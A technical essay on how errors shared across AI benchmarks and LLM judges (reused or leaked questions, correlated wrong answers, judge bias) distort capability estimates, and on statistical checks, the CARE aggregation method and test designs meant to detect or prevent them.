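The result shows that a place in the top 1% depends heavily on how one combines the scores. It does not show that 42 of the top models owed their places to error. The leaderboard's average rewards skills specific to one benchmark, which the general factor leaves out. Models near the top also have similar scores, so small changes in method can reorder them.

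### Benchmarks with common ancestors

Two of those six benchmarks come from older ones. BIG-Bench Hard consists of the 23 hardest tasks in the BIG-bench collection. According to *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the makers of MMLU-Pro filtered the questions in MMLU, an older test of knowledge, for difficulty and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. Another team corrected ambiguous questions and wrong answers in MMLU to make MMLU-Redux. Neither team systematically checked for overlap with training data, so models may have seen the original questions. HLE-Diamond is similarly derived from Humanity's Last Exam.

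The earlier estimate of how reused questions link the errors of two tests extends to tests of different sizes. If they have $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions, with $s$ in common, the correlation is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1n_2}}$$

If a refined test keeps 1,000 of an older test's 2,500 questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.63, so the two tests clearly belong in the same group.

A few duplicates between large benchmarks matter much less. If two tests of 5,000 questions each had 100 in common, the correlation would be only 0.02. But a search for identical text misses reworded questions, so the true overlap can be larger than the search finds.

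A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what the benchmark shares with others. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 65% of the English questions fell outside the subjects that their benchmarks advertise. A language model assigned the subjects with 87% accuracy, so some of this mismatch is sorting error, but the error rate is too low to explain most of it.

### Leaks and training that reach several benchmarks

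One training dataset can also contain questions from several benchmarks. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The agents read the datasets' documentation and identified 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

Nineteen of the 83 datasets contained questions from benchmarks, including Omni-MATH, TheoremQA, SciBench, LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA. Some datasets inherited the questions from other datasets. For example, Caco-1.3M contains about 38% of Omni-MATH, although its makers did not add that benchmark.

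The same dataset can contain questions from Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), TheoremQA (the use of theorems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). A model trained on it could have an advantage on all three. Grouping benchmarks by maker would not confine this error to one group, because the questions leak after the makers release them.

Li and colleagues measured what the datasets contain but did not measure how much the leaks raise scores. Developers may remove known test questions before training, and the effect of any that remain on a model's scores depends on how often they appear in its training data. The study shows that there are many opportunities for leaks across benchmarks, but it does not estimate the covariance of those leaks.

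Reusing datasets can create shared influences on benchmark scores even when no test questions leak. Nineteen datasets in the study draw directly on MATH and fourteen on GSM8K. Both benchmarks include training problems that developers may legitimately use. Models trained on many problems derived from these will have had extra training on similar tasks, which may also improve their scores on new mathematics benchmarks.

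*AI Cartography* provides an estimate for training aimed at a format. Some models on the leaderboard use a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation. After adjustment for general ability, size and other kinds of tuning, using a template was associated with gains of 1.82 units on the factor specific to IFEval and 0.29 on the one specific to MATH Level 5, and with losses of 1.03 on MuSR's factor and 0.66 on GPQA's. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 1.05 units in general ability.

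The estimates for IFEval and MATH were stable across samples of questions, but those for MuSR and GPQA were much less so. The estimates are also only associations, since developers who use templates may train their models differently in other ways. Still, when the goal is to measure reasoning, a setup choice that raises some scores and lowers others is a shared error whose loadings have opposite signs. It would make the affected benchmarks look less related than they are. This may be why most of the structures overestimated the relation between IFEval and MuSR, even though they generally underestimated relations between benchmarks.

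### Who wrote the questions?

A question's writer can introduce errors through ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, and a grader can reject a correct answer. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report, for example, that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The errors evidently lowered some models' scores more than others', so they changed the differences between models as well as the average.

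They also looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks by checking whether models that do well on one question tend to do well on the others. Experts inspected the flagged questions and found that up to 84% were flawed. Such faults are common enough to matter, but a fault in one question doesn't harm Hu's method if it stays within one group. Errors are shared only if question writers repeat the same habits in several groups.

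The evidence on how much error AI evaluations share consists only of examples. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions written by law students and legal experts. The models systematically missed questions whose correct answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above". If the same people wrote two benchmarks and often made such options the correct answer, models with this weakness would lose points on both. The study covers only one benchmark, so it does not measure this shared error.

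When AI models write the questions, different models can write the same ones. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several models generated 420 questions. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the output of two to six models each, and another 36 clusters of questions had the same task and answer in different words. The repetition rate was 38% for reasoning and logic but 2% for creative tasks.

Three reasoning benchmarks written by three different AI models would therefore not be fully separate groups. This repetition does not prove that AI-written tests favour models related to their writers. The evidence for such favouritism is stronger for AI graders, and it depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

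### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets. Two contain answers to multiple-choice questions, one from a Hugging Face leaderboard and the other from HELM, a collection of test results kept at Stanford. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong.

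| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The questions in both datasets come from the MMLU family, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted these ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a human rating is too harsh, subtracting it makes every model look too generous on that résumé, which creates a correlation even if the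 models' errors are independent.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Pairs of models on HELM also chose the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Wrong answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and that all models give the true answers to these. Two weak models also both get 200 other questions wrong, and choose the same wrong option on a third of them by chance. They therefore agree on (67 + 50)/250 = 47% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. Two strong models both get only 50 other questions wrong, so they agree on (17 + 50)/100 = 67%. The strong models' rate is higher only because wrong keys account for more of their apparent mistakes.

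Random guessing is also a weak baseline for agreement between models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would agree more often than random guessing predicts even if they had learned from entirely different data. For a panel of judges, though, the cause of the agreement matters little, because their errors are not independent if the same tempting mistake misleads several of them.

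### What nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

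If $k$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their average is as precise as that of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. On the first dataset the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two AI answers, gave 1.99.

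Kohli also simulated judges who had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the first dataset. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, whereas independent votes would have produced fewer than one such item. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped.

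The main weakness of this evidence is the standard of correctness. People disagree on many items, and if all the models share a reasonable minority reading, the analysis counts it as a shared error. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. People are not fully independent either. Groups of ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16.

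Judges from different developers shared almost as much error as judges from the same developer, with average error correlations of about 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sorting the judges into three groups by developer would therefore leave most of the shared error between the groups.

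The pattern persists in newer models. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option. That share is usually higher than the share of pairs that agree, so the figure is hard to compare with those from Kim and colleagues. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

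### Error rates and error correlation

Two judges can make the same mistake because their errors are correlated, or simply because both are often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes. If judges wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

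$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, 0.5% of false claims would get past both judges if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, because the better judge accepts no more than that.

The researchers applied this to 15 open models from five families, on five datasets of true and false claims. They compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. They set the outputs' threshold so that outputs and probes accepted the same number of claims. Two models' outputs then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, with 9.3 points due to the error rates alone and 4.0 due to correlation. For one type of probe the total was 9.1%, with 5.4 points due to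 the error rates and 3.7 due to correlation. The probes did better because of their higher accuracy rather than greater independence between their errors.

These results also suggest that wrong answer keys don't explain all of the correlation between errors. The Geometry of Truth dataset consists of carefully checked statements and should contain almost no labelling mistakes, but the correlation between output errors on it was still 0.28.

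Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a model's family is a weak predictor of how useful it will be as a second judge.

So for someone who wants a second opinion, a more accurate judge may be more useful than a less closely related one. Hu's method, by contrast, can work with large errors, but only if errors in different groups are unrelated, and a correlation of 0.26 between families is far from zero. In the earlier example with three benchmarks, the shared error had a variance of 0.3 and each separate error had a variance of 0.5. This gives a correlation of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, which is realistic for AI judges. There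 is no comparable figure for benchmarks, because the studies have not separated shared error from shared capability.

### How a judge turns one kind of error into the other

When an AI judge marks several benchmarks, mistakes it shares with the models being marked can create errors common to those benchmarks. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Some judges overrated models from their own company by a larger margin. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

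Suppose an AI judge answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Two models each answer 80 correctly, including 78 that the judge gets right and 2 that it gets wrong. Both models and the judge get the remaining 8 of the judge's 10 missed questions wrong. A model related to the judge gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 7 of these 8, and an unrelated model does so on 3. If the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, it gives the related model 78 + 7 = 85 points and the unrelated one 78 + 3 = 81, although both deserve 80.

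If the same judge marks benchmarks in all three groups, the related model gains about four points over the other model in every group. This advantage would remain even if the questions came from different writers and had no duplicates or leaks. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error separately for each model it marks, using questions with known answers.

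## Can shared errors be detected and separated?

Any three positive covariances yield three loadings, so a shared error among three benchmarks cannot be detected from their covariances. A fourth benchmark makes some shared errors detectable.

### The four-channel check

Suppose four benchmarks measure one capability with a variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Each covariance is then the product of two loadings. If we split the benchmarks into two pairs and multiply the pairs' covariances, the result contains every loading exactly once, whichever pairs we choose. So

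$$\mathrm{cov}_{12}\,\mathrm{cov}_{34}=\mathrm{cov}_{13}\,\mathrm{cov}_{24}=\mathrm{cov}_{14}\,\mathrm{cov}_{23}$$

Now let all the loadings be 1, and let a shared error add 0.3 to the covariance of benchmarks 1 and 2. The first product becomes 1.3 × 1 = 1.3, while the other two are still 1.

The psychologist Charles Spearman used this idea in 1904 to argue that one general factor lies behind pupils' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics. Statisticians later worked out how much the products could differ by chance alone, as Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*.

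A failed check does not show which benchmarks share the error. The first product would also be 1.3 if benchmarks 3 and 4 shared the error instead of 1 and 2. A fifth benchmark can distinguish these cases. When it replaces benchmark 4, the check still fails if 1 and 2 share the error, but passes if 3 and 4 do.

The cause may also be a second capability. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that exactly one of the equalities holds when two channels measure one factor and the other two measure another. A shared error in benchmarks 1 and 2 produces the same pattern.

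The check can fail without any shared error if a benchmark's scores don't rise in a straight line with the capability. Suppose the capability $X$ has a standard normal distribution, and benchmarks 1 and 2 flatten for strong models, so that they measure $X-0.2X^2$ instead of $X$. Since $X^2$ has a variance of 2, the covariance of these two benchmarks is 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.08, and the check fails. Ying and colleagues propose a version that allows for such curves. It requires transformations of the scores on tests 3 and 4 that respond to the factor in the same way as test 2 does. If the four tests are independent once the factor is fixed, the two transformed scores and the score on test 2 must have the same average at every level of test 1. Ying and colleagues applied this version to four tests of spatial ability taken by people, and found them consistent with a single factor.

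### Shared errors that pass the check

Suppose the shared error $u$ is unrelated to the capability and can affect all four benchmarks. With loadings $m$ on the capability and $a$ on the error, as before, the difference between the first two products is

$$\mathrm{cov}_{12}\,\mathrm{cov}_{34}-\mathrm{cov}_{13}\,\mathrm{cov}_{24}=\mathrm{var}(u)\,(m_1a_4-m_4a_1)(m_2a_3-m_3a_2)$$

The first bracket is zero if benchmarks 1 and 4 respond to the error and the capability in the same ratio, and the second is zero if benchmarks 2 and 3 do. All three products are equal whenever at least three of the four benchmarks have the same ratio $a/m$.

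An error in a single benchmark therefore passes, as it should, because it is not shared. But an error $u$ that affects all four benchmarks equally also passes, because the four scores still have just one thing in common, which is now $X+u$ instead of $X$. If $u$ has a variance of 0.3, every covariance is 1.3 and every product of two covariances is 1.69.

An error that affects three of the four benchmarks equally also goes undetected, because each product is then 1.3 × 1. The loadings calculated from the covariances are 1.14 for the three contaminated benchmarks and 0.88 for the clean one, and they fit all the covariances.

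The average product of three scores can expose this last error. Loadings of 1.14 and 0.88 imply that the average product for benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 is 1.3 times that for benchmarks 1, 2 and 4. But if the capability has a skewed distribution and the error a symmetric one, the two averages are actually equal. No such test can expose an error that enters every score in proportion to the capability.

### Agreement between triples

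Four groups of benchmarks contain four triples, and each triple gives its own estimates of the loadings. Comparing these estimates is another form of the four-channel check. With one capability and an error shared by benchmarks 1 and 2, the squared loading of benchmark 1 is 1.3 when we calculate it with benchmarks 2 and 3 or with 2 and 4, but 1 with benchmarks 3 and 4.

With several capabilities, we can compare the three-way arrays. A lopsided error that affects groups 1, 2 and 3 but not group 4 adds a component only to the array for those three groups, because the other three arrays all include group 4. An extra component in just one array therefore points to something that three groups share and the fourth lacks, which might be an error or a capability that the fourth group does not test. An error shared by only two groups drops out of all four arrays, so the arrays agree on the loadings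 within each group, and only the relative scales we get from covariances conflict.

The same idea works for judges that mark answers right or wrong. If three judges make independent errors, the numbers of answers with each combination of marks determine how accurate each judge is, just as three pass-fail tests determined the pass rates of two classes of models. With four judges, each judge belongs to three different trios, so its accuracy gets three estimates, which should roughly agree if the errors are independent. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) tried this with four simple classifiers, which they made as independent as they could by using different algorithms and inputs. On an artificial dataset, the errors were almost uncorrelated, and the estimates agreed to within about one percentage point. On a spam-detection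 dataset, the estimates were good for one label, where the average error covariance was 0.006, and inconsistent for the other, where it was 0.067. These examples illustrate the check more than they test it, because the researchers chose them for having classifiers that came close to independence.

For judges that give numerical scores, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prove that the trios also agree if every pair of judges has the same error covariance. They call this an unlikely coincidence, but AI judges may come close to it. In the panel Kohli studied, errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families as within them. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses similar checks to reject trios as too correlated, and acknowledges that an evaluation built on independence has "blind spots".

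Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them is inaccurate, without assuming that their errors are independent. If two judges disagree about 30 of 100 answers, at least one of them must be wrong each time, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm that never goes off falsely. But judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another, so the alarm cannot detect the errors they share.

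### How CARE separates quality from shared bias

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves, for one model of judges' votes, that a method that ignores a shared influence and treats the votes as independent can stay worse than the best possible method no matter how many judges we add. But with many judges, we can infer the shared influence from the votes, so a method that allows for it can do better.

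CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method for AI judges, allows for two kinds of dependence. A few judges may be linked directly, for instance because they are versions of the same model. A hidden influence, such as the length of an answer, may also affect many judges at once.

CARE starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix. When scores are normally distributed, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are fixed. Hidden influences fill in the zeros, so CARE looks for two matrices $S$ and $L$ such that

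$$\text{inverse covariance}\approx S-L$$

$S$ should be mostly zeros, and its remaining entries represent direct links between judges. $L$ should have low rank, meaning that a few hidden influences account for all of it. CARE penalises nonzero entries in $S$ and high rank in $L$, and finds the pair that best balances these penalties against the fit.

CARE then sorts the judges into three sets so that no link between sets exceeds a chosen threshold. Judges in different sets should be independent once quality and the hidden bias are fixed. CARE next decomposes the array of triple products into the four classes described earlier, good and bad answers with and without the bias, and calculates the probability that each answer is good.

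Zhao and colleagues simulated 12 judges in three sets, with links only between judges in the same set. Sorting the judges by their estimated links cut the error in the recovered averages more than tenfold compared with sorting them at random, though real judges may not divide into such separate sets.

When quality, bias and scores are all normally distributed, the array is useless, because opposite deviations from the average are equally likely and the products of three deviations cancel out. CARE can then use only $L$, and the rotation problem returns. To solve it, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality and the biases have different strengths, and that their lists of links to the judges are at right angles, meaning that the products of matching entries sum to zero. The second assumption fails if quality and length both raise every judge's score, because all the products are then positive.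 Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from right angles cause only small errors, but a bias common to all judges would be a large departure.

### How well does CARE work?

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with human ratings, using 11 to 20 small open models as judges. For six of the datasets, the judges gave numerical ratings, and the researchers used the covariance version of CARE. The table shows the average distance from the human rating.

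| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE | Reduction against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 | 18% |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 12% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 14% |
| Summarize (summaries) | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 5% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 9% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 33% |

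The paper's headline reduction of up to 26.8% is for CARE relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Plain averaging already achieves most of that reduction, and CARE improves on averaging by about 9%.

On the other six datasets, the judges chose between two options, and the researchers tried both versions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and "best existing method" means the best of seven alternatives, including the plain average.

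| Dataset | Plain average | Best existing method | CARE, covariances | CARE, array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 72.6 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 68.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The array version beat the plain average on every dataset and lost to an existing method only on PKU-Safer, by 0.4 points. The covariance version did worse than the plain average on three datasets, and on SHP it was barely better than guessing. This supports using third moments where the data allow it. But Zhao and colleagues also helped CARE by using 15% of each dataset, with its human labels, to choose the strength of the penalties.

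They also tested shared bias directly by adding emojis or a fake citation to answers, which should not affect quality. On a ten-point scale, fake citations moved the plain average by 0.33 points and CARE's score by 0.23, while emojis moved them by 0.51 and 0.38. CARE reduced the effect of fake citations by about 30% and that of emojis by about 25%.

### Which component is quality?

By default, CARE treats the strongest influence in $L$ as quality. Zhao and colleagues found that the strongest recovered influence came closest to human ratings on all six rating datasets. But in a simulation where a bias was stronger than quality, the covariance version's accuracy fell towards chance. Something similar may have happened on SHP. The array version stayed accurate in that simulation, but the researchers gave it the correct sets of judges and some labelled answers to identify quality.

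The other rule of thumb is to identify quality as the influence that affects most judges about equally. One experiment shows a pattern this rule can use. To test whether CARE could separate quality from bias, the researchers added two human raters and two simple programs to the FeedbackQA judges. One program scored answers by their length and the other by particular words. The influence identified as quality had loadings of 0.34 on both people and at most 0.10 on the programs. A second influence had loadings of 0.74 on the length program, 0.60 on one small language model, and close to zero on both people. CARE can evidently isolate a bias that is strong in a few judges. The rule would fail for a bias that most judges share, because that bias would also seem to affect most judges about equally.

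Even a perfect estimate of what judges agree on may not measure quality. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert judge prefers A to B, but two general-purpose judges prefer B. A beats B in only 31% of pooled comparisons, and more comparisons would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. The paper's method estimates the consensus and the pattern of disagreement separately, so it shows that one judge ranks the answers differently, but recognizing that judge as the expert still requires outside knowledge.

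### Designs that prevent shared errors

Since some shared errors leave no trace in the scores, it is better to keep them out when choosing or building the tests. Researchers can group benchmarks by origin, have separate teams write private tests, test every capability by several methods, or have people check a sample of the answers. These designs deal with different mechanisms:

| Source of shared error | Grouping by origin | Private tests | Several methods | Checked answers |
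|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused questions | Yes, if documented | Yes | No | No |
| One team's writing style | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Common answer format | No | Only if formats differ | Yes | No |
| Leaked questions | Only within a group | Yes, while private | No | No |
| Training for a type of task | No | No | Partly | No |
| One AI grader | No | Only if graders differ | Yes, if grading varies | Yes |
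| Models that notice tests | No | No | Partly | No |

Grouping benchmarks by origin works because Hu's method allows any correlation between errors within a group. One can link every two benchmarks that share questions, writers or a grader, and put benchmarks in the same group if they are linked directly or through other benchmarks. If one AI judge grades every benchmark, they all fall into a single group, but the method needs three. CARE finds such links from the scores, whereas this procedure finds them from documentation. Using both is helpful because documentation can identify a grader that affects every score equally, while the scores can show links that nobody wrote down.

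Private tests give more protection, as long as each team writes its own questions and answer keys and arranges its own marking. The teams need to agree on which capabilities to test, because every group must cover all of them, but they should not exchange sample questions. The protection is limited because a developer that runs a test on its own servers can see the questions, and practice on similar tasks raises scores even on an unseen test.

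Private tests can also measure the errors of public ones. If a public benchmark and its private twin respond equally to a capability, subtracting one score from the other cancels the capability and leaves a gap made up of the effect of leaks plus noise. Otherwise, some of the capability remains in the gap. Zhang and colleagues' new arithmetic problems are such a twin for GSM8K. With twins for two benchmarks, the covariance of the two gaps across models is $a_1a_2\,\mathrm{var}(u)$, the same term that distorts the benchmarks' covariance. Researchers can also check whether the gaps grow with capability, but they must measure capability with a different private test so that the same error doesn't enter both sides of the comparison.

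### Several methods for each capability

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits with each of several methods. For AI, the traits could be reasoning and knowledge, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions, short answers that a program checks, and long answers that an AI judge grades.

Suppose each score is the sum of a capability, an error specific to the method, and noise. The capabilities have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, and each method's error has a variance of 0.3. The errors are unrelated to the capabilities and to one another.

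| Pair of scores | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Same capability, different methods | 1 |
| Different capabilities, same method | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Different capabilities, different methods | 0.6 |

Subtracting 0.6 from 0.9 gives the variance of the method's error. We could not make this comparison with ordinary benchmarks, because we would not know whether two scores rise together due to what the benchmarks measure or how they measure it.

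This design also suits Hu's method. If the benchmarks are grouped by test method, every group covers all the capabilities, and errors due to a test method stay inside its group. For example, four capabilities and three test methods give three groups of four benchmarks. The design cannot remove an error that all the test methods share, such as sensitivity to a particular style of instruction.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to existing benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of the analysis. Their results suggest that a benchmark's method strongly affects its scores. Scores on the gender and race versions of the same bias benchmark were more alike than scores on different benchmarks of gender bias.

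Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers graded by exact matching, and free answers graded by an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for concept. When the formats were reduced to AI judges and everything else, it was 0.53 for format and slightly negative for concept. Multiple-choice benchmarks and free-answer benchmarks graded by exact matching were not clearly separate, which suggests that the judge matters more than the freedom to write an answer.

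Existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and method, so these coefficients cannot fully separate the two. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability. Their work shows that grading is a plausible source of shared error, but measuring that error would require a purpose-built set of tests.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to prompts. It treats paraphrasing, translation and longer conversations as methods, and proposes splitting changes in a model's answers into parts due to a real trait, the method, and random error. If translation changes a model's answers a lot but paraphrasing does not, the instability is specific to translation. The proposal is theoretical and excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, because changing one character in them can change the whole meaning.

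### Trusted labels

A few answers that reliable people have marked can help in two ways, which need very different numbers of labels.

Deciding which component is quality takes only a few human-marked answers, because there are only a few candidates. People can mark answers on which two components disagree. If they side with the right component 80% of the time, the majority verdict across 20 such answers will identify it with probability above 99%.

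A few human labels can also teach a judge where people set the boundaries between grades. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied programs that grade how relevant a text is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels for the top three search results helped much less, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

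Correcting a judge's average error takes more labels. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 80%. People then check another 200 answers, chosen at random, that the judge has also marked. If the judge's acceptance rate on these is 8 points higher than the people's, the corrected accuracy is 80 − 8 = 72%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as

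$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $m$ is the number of checked answers, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's mark and the person's mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, as long as the people are right and the checked answers are typical.

A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of all answers and wrongly rejects 2%, the standard error is about 2.4 points. With the 200 human labels alone it would be 3.2 points, and matching the precision achieved with the judge would take about 345 human labels. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

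Another approach estimates how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then uses those rates to correct the measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that such a correction beats human marking alone in some conditions but not all. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of answers. The rates may also differ between models, since judges favour answers that match their own mistakes. Rates estimated from one model's answers can therefore mislead when applied to another's.

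Correcting every model separately on every benchmark, with fresh random samples, removes the judge's shared bias and leaves sampling error, which is unrelated across groups. At 200 labels for each of 100 models on 12 benchmarks, this takes 240,000 labels. Correcting two of the three groups would be enough if the judge's error were unrelated to capability, because an error in only one group would then be harmless. But Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, so the uncorrected group would still have distorted loadings.

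Checking answers doesn't expose leaks, because a memorised answer is still correct. To detect leaks, researchers need a trusted test rather than trusted labels. In the earlier example with a leaked benchmark A and a clean benchmark B, the array gave one component that affected both and one that affected only A. If B is private and graded by people, the component that affects both cannot be a leak or an AI grader's preferences. The component that affects only A could be a leak or a skill that only A tests, and researchers could tell which by using a private test equivalent to A.

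## How many AI models would the method need?

The results so far assume exact averages over a whole population of models. Researchers have only a sample, so every covariance and every average product of three scores has sampling error. The error in the average products of three scores is large unless the sample contains thousands of models.

### The noise in third moments

Skewness is usually defined as the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If $n$ independent models have roughly normal scores, the standard error of the skewness estimate is about $\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 0.17 for 200 models and 0.04 for 4,000. Cubing gives extreme models a lot of influence, so a model three standard deviations above average counts as much as 27 models that are one standard deviation above.

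Hu's array uses three different scores, which reduces the noise somewhat. If the scores are roughly normal with a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of their average product is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+3\rho^2+2\rho^3}{n}}$$

Suppose that a general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, a specific skill for 16% and independent error for 20%. The loading on the specific skill is then 0.4. If only a fifth of models have the skill, its skewness is 1.5, and it adds 0.4³ × 1.5 = 0.096 to the average product of the scores on three benchmarks that test it. These benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, so with 200 models the standard error of that average is 0.14, which is larger than the skill's contribution.

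It takes about 3,900 models to reduce the standard error to a third of that contribution, and about 35,000 if the skill's skewness is only 0.5. By the same standard, about 580 models are enough to detect the skill in the covariance between two of the benchmarks. These figures are rough because the other entries in the array add some information, but skewed scores tend to vary more from sample to sample than normal ones.

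### How many models have complete scores?

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists how many models have published results for individual questions on each of 84 benchmarks. The table shows four of these benchmarks, with the Open LLM Leaderboard for comparison.

| Source of scores | Models | Standard error of skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48 | 0.35 |
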